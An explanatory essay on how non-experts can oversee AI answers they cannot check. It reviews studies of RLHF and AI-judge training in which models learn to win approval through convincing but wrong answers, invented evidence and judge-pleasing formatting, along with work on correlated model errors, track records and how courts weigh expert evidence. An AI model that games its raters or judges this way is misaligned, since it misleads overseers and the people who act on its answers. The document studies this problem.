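*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice, with 288 people in total. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. In the third experiment, people could tell the two apart better than chance, so the preference doesn't require mistaking the model's advice for a lawyer's. The study didn't test whether participants would reject bad advice, so it doesn't show how often laypeople would catch it.

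### How approval can reward persuasion

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Human raters score the model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

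*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could go wrong. Developers want correct answers, but they collect the approval of raters who are short of time. Earlier studies found that such raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or wordy. The reward model learns these preferences along with the sensible ones. Training then pushes the model towards whatever scores well, so it does not favour a correct answer over a convincing wrong one that scores equally well.

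Whether that makes the overseer worse off depends on what replaces the errors that raters catch. Suppose that out of 100 wrong answers, 50 have obvious errors and 50 have subtle ones. If raters catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, they catch 50 wrong answers and miss 50.

| After training | Wrong answers left | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 50% | 50 |
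| Every caught error becomes a correct answer | 50 | 32% | 34 |
| Every obvious error becomes a subtle one | 100 | 20% | 80 |

The catch rate falls in both of the lower rows, but the overseer is better off in the middle row, because fewer errors get past her, and much worse off in the bottom row. A falling catch rate alone therefore does not show that training on approval does harm. We also need to know whether the model became more accurate.

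### The experiment and its critics

Wen and colleagues measured both. In the question-answering half of their study, a model read a story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. In the programming half, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They were not strictly non-experts, since with more time they could probably have done much of the work, but the time limit put them in a similar position.

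RLHF raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely changed how many were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people became much more likely to approve the answer:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
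| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points in the first and last rows mean that the catch rate fell from 59% to 35% on stories and from 70% to 52% on programs. People spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

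Judging by the evaluators' comments, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves before training, sometimes defending one option and then the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and quoted invented evidence that supported them. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but tended to fail the evaluator's first test. Non-expert overseers depend on contradictions and simple checks like these to spot wrong answers.

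In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They were trying to build on the study when they noticed that the models they trained with its code gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. During training, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. In the programming half of the study, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which might itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

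They then reran one of the three setups, the stories with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had stayed at around 50%. They found no sign of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

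A further run complicates their explanation. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their own definition the reward hacking had disappeared even without the full text. The missing text clearly stopped the model from learning to answer correctly, but some other change, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning, must account for part of the difference.

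Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody has measured whether those answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They object that the experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is when paid raters score answers in a properly built training process, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

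The original researchers reply that the limits were deliberate. They argue that real raters cannot read a long article for every answer, and that cutting off long inputs is common in training software. They still say the deception was unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply works better for the reward model than for the model being trained. A judge who cannot consult the story is quite a good stand-in for a non-expert, who also has to judge an argument by how it sounds. But a hospital would use an AI system because the system has information that the administrator lacks, whereas the model being trained has never seen most of the story. Such a model can hardly earn approval by being right, which moves the experiment towards the bottom row of the earlier table. However, when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and approval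 of wrong answers rose much less, so the models had some room to improve and the choice of reward made a difference.

### What models learn from AI judges

Developers increasingly use another AI system as the judge during training, and researchers can study this setup on problems with known answers. When training exploits the judge's mistakes, researchers call it judge hacking.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model's approval rate for its answers rose from 72% to 94%, while their true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Using the same method and data but rewarding answers that were actually correct produced no such inflation. The new wrong answers also fooled judges that had not been used in training. A panel of three judges from different model families still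 accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the models from reasoning at length. With p for accuracy, c for the judge's catch rate and f for its false alarm rate, as before, the gap between approval and accuracy is:

approval − accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − c) − pf

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − p. When the model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the gap after training was under nine percentage points. Judge hacking can therefore widen the gap much less when the model is usually right, although judges can still catch only a very small share of its remaining errors.

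Even simple errors can be accepted. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a similar experiment, in which a model had to find how many pictures three people drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge several times its size accepted the answer. Stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, the strongest judge in the main experiments accepted about half of them, while the others accepted 76% to 99%.

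These models are tiny by current standards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much more capable Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, rewarding it for the approval of a weaker Gemini judge. Accuracy rose from slightly below 66% to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Without an answer key, the developers would not have known when to stop training.

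The same paper gives a reason to expect persuasion to carry over to new questions. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for correctness did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. The drop was smaller for models rewarded for approval. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. They also tried to help the judge by making the model write its solution in short numbered steps, but this lowered peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse.

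Judge hacking doesn't happen in every training run. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run in which judged accuracy on factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95% because the model had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold text in a style that led the judge to mark answers correct. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the right answer. Runs with other models and reward combinations in the same series looked normal. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly reports that training exploited a judge's weakness only when the model already produced the exploit often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

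Zhou found that the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, instead of 71.9%, when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also reports that AI judges rejected more wrong answers if they answered the question first, though the improvement was smaller. This remedy is less useful to a non-expert, because Zhou's judge could solve these problems when it tried. An administrator who wrote down her own guess at the kidney dose, and accepted only a protocol that matched it, would catch most wrong doses but also reject most of the right ones.

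### The argument without the disputed experiment

Most of the argument doesn't depend on the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Studies of medical advice and of persuasion by language models show that people approve convincing wrong answers. Experiments with AI judges show that training against a judge with exploitable weaknesses can raise approval while accuracy stays flat or falls, and Zhou's comparison with a correctness reward makes the training method an unlikely explanation.

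No sound experiment has trained a capable model on the ratings of real people and then measured how often they catch its remaining errors. AI judges are an imperfect substitute because they may share blind spots with the model they are judging, and because the model gets thousands of verdicts from the same judge, which makes a weakness easier to find. Human raters differ from one another, and a model trained through a reward model would have to find weaknesses that the reward model and the people share. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence about RLHF. It tested what models claimed when they had been told that a feature was present, absent or unknown, and found that RLHF made them more likely to claim it was present regardless. But it did not measure whether people believed those claims.

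The programming half of the disputed study is still the closest thing to direct evidence. The critics found faults in it but did not rerun it. It is reasonable to believe that training a model on human approval can make people less likely to catch its errors, but not to rely on 24 or 18 points as the size of the effect.

The risk should be greatest where raters cannot check the answer and the model often cannot get it right, and smaller where developers can score answers with tests or pay specialists to score them. The administrator doesn't know which situation applied to questions about blood thinners. If the protocol contains no contradictions, the model may be good at dosing, or its training may have removed the contradictions but left the wrong doses.

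## Judging the source instead of the answer

An overseer who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell whether its source is usually right. People do this whenever they choose a doctor or a mechanic. The hospital administrator could assess how far to trust the AI system that produced the kidney figure, instead of checking the figure itself. She might also have to choose between two systems, one that halves the dose and one that cuts it by a quarter.

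### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001), which describes a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A fellow scientist could compare each expert's claims with what she already knows, but the novice has no opinions about the field, or none she trusts enough to use.

Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is therefore blind. Goldman disagreed. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds to think those reasons are good. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

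Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use:

- the experts' arguments, and how each deals with the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". All five kinds of evidence also exist for AI systems, but some are much less useful for judging AI systems than for judging people, and one may be more useful.

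### Arguments and interests

Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only experts can know whether it is true. An expert's argument consists largely of esoteric claims, so a novice can seldom judge it on its merits. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman took this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He was more wary of quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

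In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) objects that a well-prepared debater will beat an expert who debates badly. Grundmann, in a handbook chapter called *Experts*, gives debate performance almost no weight as a sign of expertise. A novice can count rebuttals, but she would need expertise to tell which are good.

Language models make the sign weaker still, because they can produce a fluent rebuttal in seconds whether or not they are right.

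An expert's interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Checking interests helps the novice when only one of the two experts has something to gain. In long-running disputes, each side usually accuses the other of having something to gain. Levy points out that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and that judging whose incentives distort more takes knowledge of the field.

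Nearly every AI developer profits when customers find its model convincing, so the administrator has reason to discount what all of them claim. But that shared incentive won't help her choose between two commercial systems. A supplier's financial interest would help if the maker of one blood thinner had supplied one of the systems.

### Benchmarks as credentials

A layperson can tell from someone's pharmacy degree that pharmacy experts tested them and were satisfied. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, serve the same purpose for AI. Specialists write the questions and decide the correct answers, and anyone can read the score.

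A medical degree is good evidence of much more than the ability to pass exams. Someone who has one has usually also worked under supervision, and will probably notice if a prescription leaves out the patient's weight. We know from long experience which human abilities go together. We have much less experience with AI models, and their abilities may go together differently.

Scores on different tests tend to rise together. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) placed hundreds of models on a single capability scale that correlated at 0.93 with a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Even so, the paper calls the inference from such scores to wider performance "not established". Capability is also a poor guide to some other traits. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites three models with similar measured capability whose safety scores were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19.

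The form of the question also matters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) asked models the GPQA science questions without the answer options. All the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of questions. The multiple-choice format had mostly hidden these joint failures, because with four options a large group of guessers nearly always includes someone who is right. A request for an AI system to write a dosing protocol doesn't come with answer options.

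A score can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on applying rules, such as those for who qualifies for a benefit. Several results did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and test set-up, though no developer had announced a new version. The administrator may be relying on the score of a model that her hospital no longer uses.

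Finally, developers and researchers often have one model mark another's answers, and the choice of marker affects the result. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model in this role overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. If both models give the same wrong answer, the marker counts it as correct.

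### When agreement counts

If two AI systems both say the dose should be halved, the administrator will probably feel more confident, but she shouldn't if one system would repeat whatever the other said. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers he has, their agreement is no extra evidence that he is right.

Goldman puts this in terms of probabilities. When a second source agrees with the first:

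new odds = old odds × P(second agrees, if first is right) / P(second agrees, if first is wrong)

Suppose the administrator is 75% sure of the first system's answer, and the second system agrees with right answers 90% of the time. If it agrees with only 10% of the first system's wrong answers, its agreement should make her 96% sure. If it agrees with 60% of them, she should be 82% sure. If it agrees with 90% of them, she should stay at 75%. Its agreement gives her no evidence whenever it agrees with wrong answers as often as with right ones, even if it isn't a copy of the first system.

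Goldman thought a novice could often assume that scientists are somewhat independent of one another, because they criticise one another's work. Levy replies that scientists must also take much of that work on trust, and that only someone who knows the field can tell when they trust too much. For AI models, anyone with an answer key can measure the dependence between them directly.

### Models that make the same mistakes

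Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, with more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

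Later studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems.

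Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Human panels were about twice as independent as the models.

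The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the nine models were again worth only two votes on a different task with fixed answers.

An overseer who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

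share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In their example, one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The table shows the results for different correlations, and how many of the better model's errors the other would expose by disagreeing.

| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
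| 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so getting the second opinion from another company gained nothing there. Gorbett and colleagues found only a slight benefit when they read the verdicts of 15 open models from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, pairing different families raised that share slightly.

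Some pairs of models are less alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and lower-tier open models, though a weaker checker will also make more mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude and Gemini. In Kohli's panel, however, a Claude and a Gemini model had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. The versions and measures differed, but a low correlation on other tasks does not guarantee a low one on dosing.

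A model's consistency is also weak evidence that its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often right, but the link was weak. When GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer to a GPQA question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

Disagreement is more useful to her. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when unanimous and 63% of the time otherwise. If two systems give different doses, at least one of them is wrong, so she has a good reason to call a pharmacist before anyone gets hurt.

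### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Novices can use them because a claim that only experts can assess at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can check later (exoteric). In 2000, ordinary people could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say how to fix it but can feel whether a repair worked. After verifying a few experts this way, a novice can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train and recommend.

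Laypeople can never check the answers to many questions themselves. Grundmann notes that fields such as history and philosophy make few predictions, and that scientists often test their predictions in laboratories, with results a layperson can't interpret. Levy's example is a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new ones work, you know that he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, you would have to assign a large sample of drivers to mechanics at random.

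As with the brake pads, the administrator can't tell from patients' outcomes whether the kidney dose was right. She therefore can't grade the AI's answers herself, but she can ask pharmacists to grade a sample of them.

Suppose they check 100 of the system's dosing answers, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. So at 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n checks without an error. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 such checks, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error among the 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

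The calculation assumes the pharmacists notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, a clean record is consistent with an error rate as high as about 3.7%.

It also covers only questions like those in the sample. If five of the 100 answers concerned patients with weak kidneys, the clean record rules out only error rates above 45% for those patients. The administrator would do better to have the pharmacists check more of the cases that worry her most, and to calculate a separate limit for them.

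Some faults also appear only on some runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out work on a computer, on 20 tasks. The smallest model did damage on seven, and each of the four most capable models did damage on only one. But no task went wrong on every run, so a single trial of each could easily have missed the damage. An agent that fails on one run in ten will pass a single trial 90% of the time.

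Choosing the system with the best record is also risky, because some records are good by luck. A system with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 100 answers right in a row. If a hospital tests 20 such systems, the chance that at least one gets a perfect record is 62%. The hospital should test the winner again on new cases before relying on its record.

The opinions of people who were merely lucky can also spread through a group. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist could see everyone else's complete and correctly scored record, and moved towards the opinions of those with the best records. The group ended up less accurate than when its members ignored each other's opinions. Early leaders were often just lucky, but the others adopted their views, and soon opinions were so similar that nobody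 could tell from the records who was better. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting the records.

An overseer of AI, however, has an advantage over Goldman's novice in being able to test the sources. A hospital can give two AI systems the same 300 old cases in an afternoon and pay pharmacists to mark the answers, whereas a juror, as Goldman says, cannot collect the track records of two rival expert witnesses. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

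### Levy's case for giving up the problem

Levy has an objection that applies to all five kinds of evidence. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field, as when a physicist tries to settle a dispute in epidemiology. These judgments are usually unreliable. A novice who decides whether a consensus is independent enough, or which expert has worse incentives, is making the same kind of judgment with even less knowledge, and so has less reason to trust it.

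Levy accepts that people use Goldman's evidence and often learn the truth from it, but he thinks it only extends trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will trust their graduates, and someone who trusts a group of dissenters will trust the people that group honours. Both are checking credentials, but neither can tell by doing so whose initial trust was well placed. Levy would change novices' surroundings so that the signs of trustworthiness they see are more often accurate, instead of looking for better advice to give them. A similar problem arose in markets when buyers no longer knew sellers personally, and trade associations and governments found other ways to vouch for quality.

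Grundmann sees a similar circularity in appeals to expert agreement, since laypeople must already know who the experts are. He thinks they can avoid it by treating members of the scientific community as experts and following their consensus, unless they learn that the community's standards have broken down.

Levy is right that the administrator's 100 marked answers only transfer her trust in the pharmacists to the AI system. In a hospital this is a small concession, because hardly anyone disputes that pharmacists know about doses, and marking a sample takes far less work than reviewing every answer. His objection is stronger in public controversies, where people disagree about who should do the marking. It will also be stronger in hospitals if AI systems become better at dosing than the pharmacists who mark their answers.

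## How judges and jurors evaluate expert evidence

In a lawsuit, each side usually brings its own experts. A judge, and often a jury, must decide which experts to trust, though few judges or jurors could do the experts' work. Psychologists have spent decades testing how well they do this.

### The American procedure

A US judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert. If the judge allows the testimony, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine the expert and call another one to contradict it. The jury then decides how much weight to give the testimony.

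Since the 1920s, many judges had simply asked whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves. It suggested several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory, and whether a test could prove it wrong (falsifiability)
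- whether other scientists have reviewed the work before publication
- how often the technique gives wrong answers, and what standards control its use
- whether specialists generally accept it

The Court wanted judges to focus only on "principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate", as quoted by the Manhattan Institute. A judge who doesn't know whether a drug causes birth defects might still recognise a badly designed study. The justices also expected cross-examination, opposing experts and the judge's instructions to protect jurors from any bad science that got through.

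Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that each of these must be more likely than not. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the rule changed because many courts had been leaving weaknesses in an expert's method for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have ruled on them.

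### Judges as gatekeepers

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. Most did understand peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can apply by finding out what specialists think. Judges seem to prefer the criteria they understand. Studies of published rulings, reviewed by the Federal Judicial Center (the federal courts' research agency), suggest that judges examined experts more actively after *Daubert* but still relied mostly on general acceptance.

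A judge who can't define falsifiability might still notice a bad study, so a survey can't settle how well judges screen evidence. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested this more directly in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work.

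Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about a version with no control group to compare the men with, a version with a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a version in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the outcome.

About 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence. Neither flaws in the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected their decisions. If we count the flawed studies as wrong outputs, the judges' catch rate and false alarm rate were both about 83%, the same as if they had excluded five in six experts at random.

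Judges can have legal reasons to exclude a sound study, for example if they think jurors don't need it. So few judges were willing to admit anything that the flaws could also have little effect on their rulings. But a later experiment, from 2019, found the same insensitivity when judges were inclined to admit the evidence. *Making Science Clear in Court*, an Association for Psychological Science overview by the psychologist Margaret Kovera, reports that those judges were likely to allow testimony based on an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable.

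Rulings in real cases became stricter after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes an analysis of reported cases by Dixon and Gill, who found that the likelihood of a dispute about reliability rose from 68–71% in the four years before the decision to 76–89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable. But nobody knew independently which evidence in these cases was sound, so the figures can't show whether judges were getting better at excluding bad science or were excluding more science regardless of its quality.

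### What jurors notice

In an experiment published in 2009, McAuliff, Kovera and Nuñez tested the effect of similar flaws on 248 people eligible for jury service. Participants rated the evidence lower when the expert's study had no control group, but not when it had a confound or a biased experimenter. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) repeated the test with 223 people and a different case, about child sexual abuse, in which the defence expert had studied witnesses' memory. Again, participants rated the evidence lower only when the study had no control group.

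A missing control group may be easier to notice than a confound because the reader only has to ask, "Compared with what?" To spot a confound, the reader has to think of another explanation for the result, which often takes knowledge of the subject. Even so, Kovera reports in her overview that jurors in several of her studies failed to recognise a missing control group.

Noticing that evidence is weak doesn't always change the verdict either. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on a well-known clinical theory about how abused children behave. They rated the clinical theory as stronger than a control testimony, although both rested on clinical intuition. Their verdicts didn't consistently follow these ratings. Some gap is reasonable because jurors have other evidence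 to consider, but an AI overseer who senses that an answer is weak and approves it anyway has not caught the error.

### Cross-examination and opposing experts

The Supreme Court's other safeguards depend on lawyers. Kovera and two colleagues gave lawyers the same sexual harassment materials that the judges had read, which included either a sound study or a flawed one. Regardless of the study's quality, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it. Few of the questions they planned for cross-examination concerned the study's design, and they challenged the design as often when it was sound as when it was flawed.

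A lawyer is paid to oppose the other side's expert, so a 95% false alarm rate may be good advocacy. But it means jurors can't learn much from the fact that a lawyer has objected.

Researchers have also tested what happens when jurors get better help than these lawyers would have provided. The *Association for Psychological Science* overview gives these results:

| Help given to jurors | Problem in the evidence | Did it help them judge quality? |
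|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination informed by science | Missing control group | Yes |
| Cross-examination | Study didn't measure what it was meant to | No |
| Cross-examination | Unreliable psychological test | No |
| Opposing expert | Flawed study | No, they doubted both experts |
| Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | Flawed study | Yes |

The fourth row comes from work by Lora Levett and Kovera. In their 2008 experiment, people read a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods. Participants gave more guilty verdicts when there was an opposing expert, whether or not that expert discussed the methods and whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. Levett and Kovera later found that an opposing expert made jurors question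 whether other scientists accepted the research, which led them to doubt both witnesses.

Jurors can make worse decisions if they become more sceptical of sound and flawed experts alike. Suppose they hear 100 experts, of whom 80 are sound, and reject 30% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. They judge 62 experts correctly, accepting 56 sound ones and rejecting six flawed ones. If testimony from opposing experts raises both rejection rates to 60%, the jurors reject 12 flawed experts but accept only 32 sound ones, so they judge 44 correctly.

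Some experiments appear to contradict Levett and Kovera. In a simulated sexual assault trial with 155 participants, a prosecution witness made invalid claims about matching hairs. A defence expert who explained the limits of the method increased the number of not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But no participants heard valid hair evidence, so the defence expert may have made them better at recognising invalid evidence or more doubtful of hair evidence in general.

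*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) provides stronger contrary evidence. Participants heard two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak. All of them heard the experts cross-examined on matters such as their credentials. Half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research, and this half was more likely to reach the verdict that the stronger research supported. Participants who enjoy thinking hard about problems also did better.

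This shows that laypeople can use a good criticism when they get one. No lawyer made a plausible but mistaken attack on the stronger research, so it doesn't show whether laypeople can tell good criticism from bad. In a real trial, both lawyers attack the other side's evidence, and Kovera's results suggest that their choice of what to attack depends little on the quality of the research.

Participants also deliberated in groups, and a group was more likely to reach the accurate verdict when members who favoured the stronger expert talked more about the experts themselves and less about the research. These members had already picked the right side, and talking about credentials helped them persuade the others. The same arguments would presumably also help someone who had picked the wrong side.

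The visual demonstration in the last row of the table showed jurors the flaws in a study and explained how they invalidated the expert's conclusion. That explanation may be why the demonstration worked when spoken testimony hadn't, since hearing that a study had no control group helps only jurors who know why that matters.

### Neutral experts, joint questioning and training

Judges can appoint an expert who works for neither side, though they do so only occasionally. In the 1990s, a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who found no clear evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question. A neutral panel removes the experts' incentive to favor the side paying them. But it helps mainly by giving the court a better answer to defer to. It doesn't make judges or jurors better at evaluating the evidence themselves,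 and the judge still has to choose the right scientists.

Another remedy is to question the experts together, so they have to answer each other's points. Australian courts have used this widely. This should make it easier to see exactly where the experts disagree, though it could also favour the more confident speaker. There is still little evidence on how well it works. Kovera (2024) lists a $260,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation, for 2010 to 2013, to test joint testimony as a remedy for partisanship. Her research page, *Expert Evidence*, describes a project on whether changing how experts testify improves jurors' decisions, with the data analysis still under way.

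Training judges looks more promising. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did and the study with a confound lower, so they were better at telling good work from bad. However, the experiment did not assign judges to training at random, and those who chose to study science may already have been better at evaluating research.

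Written primers are a cheaper way to teach judges about scientific evidence. The Federal Judicial Center publishes a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with chapters on subjects such as statistics and epidemiology, and Britain's Royal Society has produced shorter guides for judges. A judge can look up what a confound is, but that helps only if she suspects the study has one. Kovera points out that psychology departments often require doctoral students to take semester-long courses in research methods, so it would be surprising if a few pages had the same effect.

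### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts who use AI to reach an opinion, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. Furman's report gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, says that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

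Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the standards for expert testimony. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, except the output of basic scientific instruments. In May 2025, the drafting committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments.

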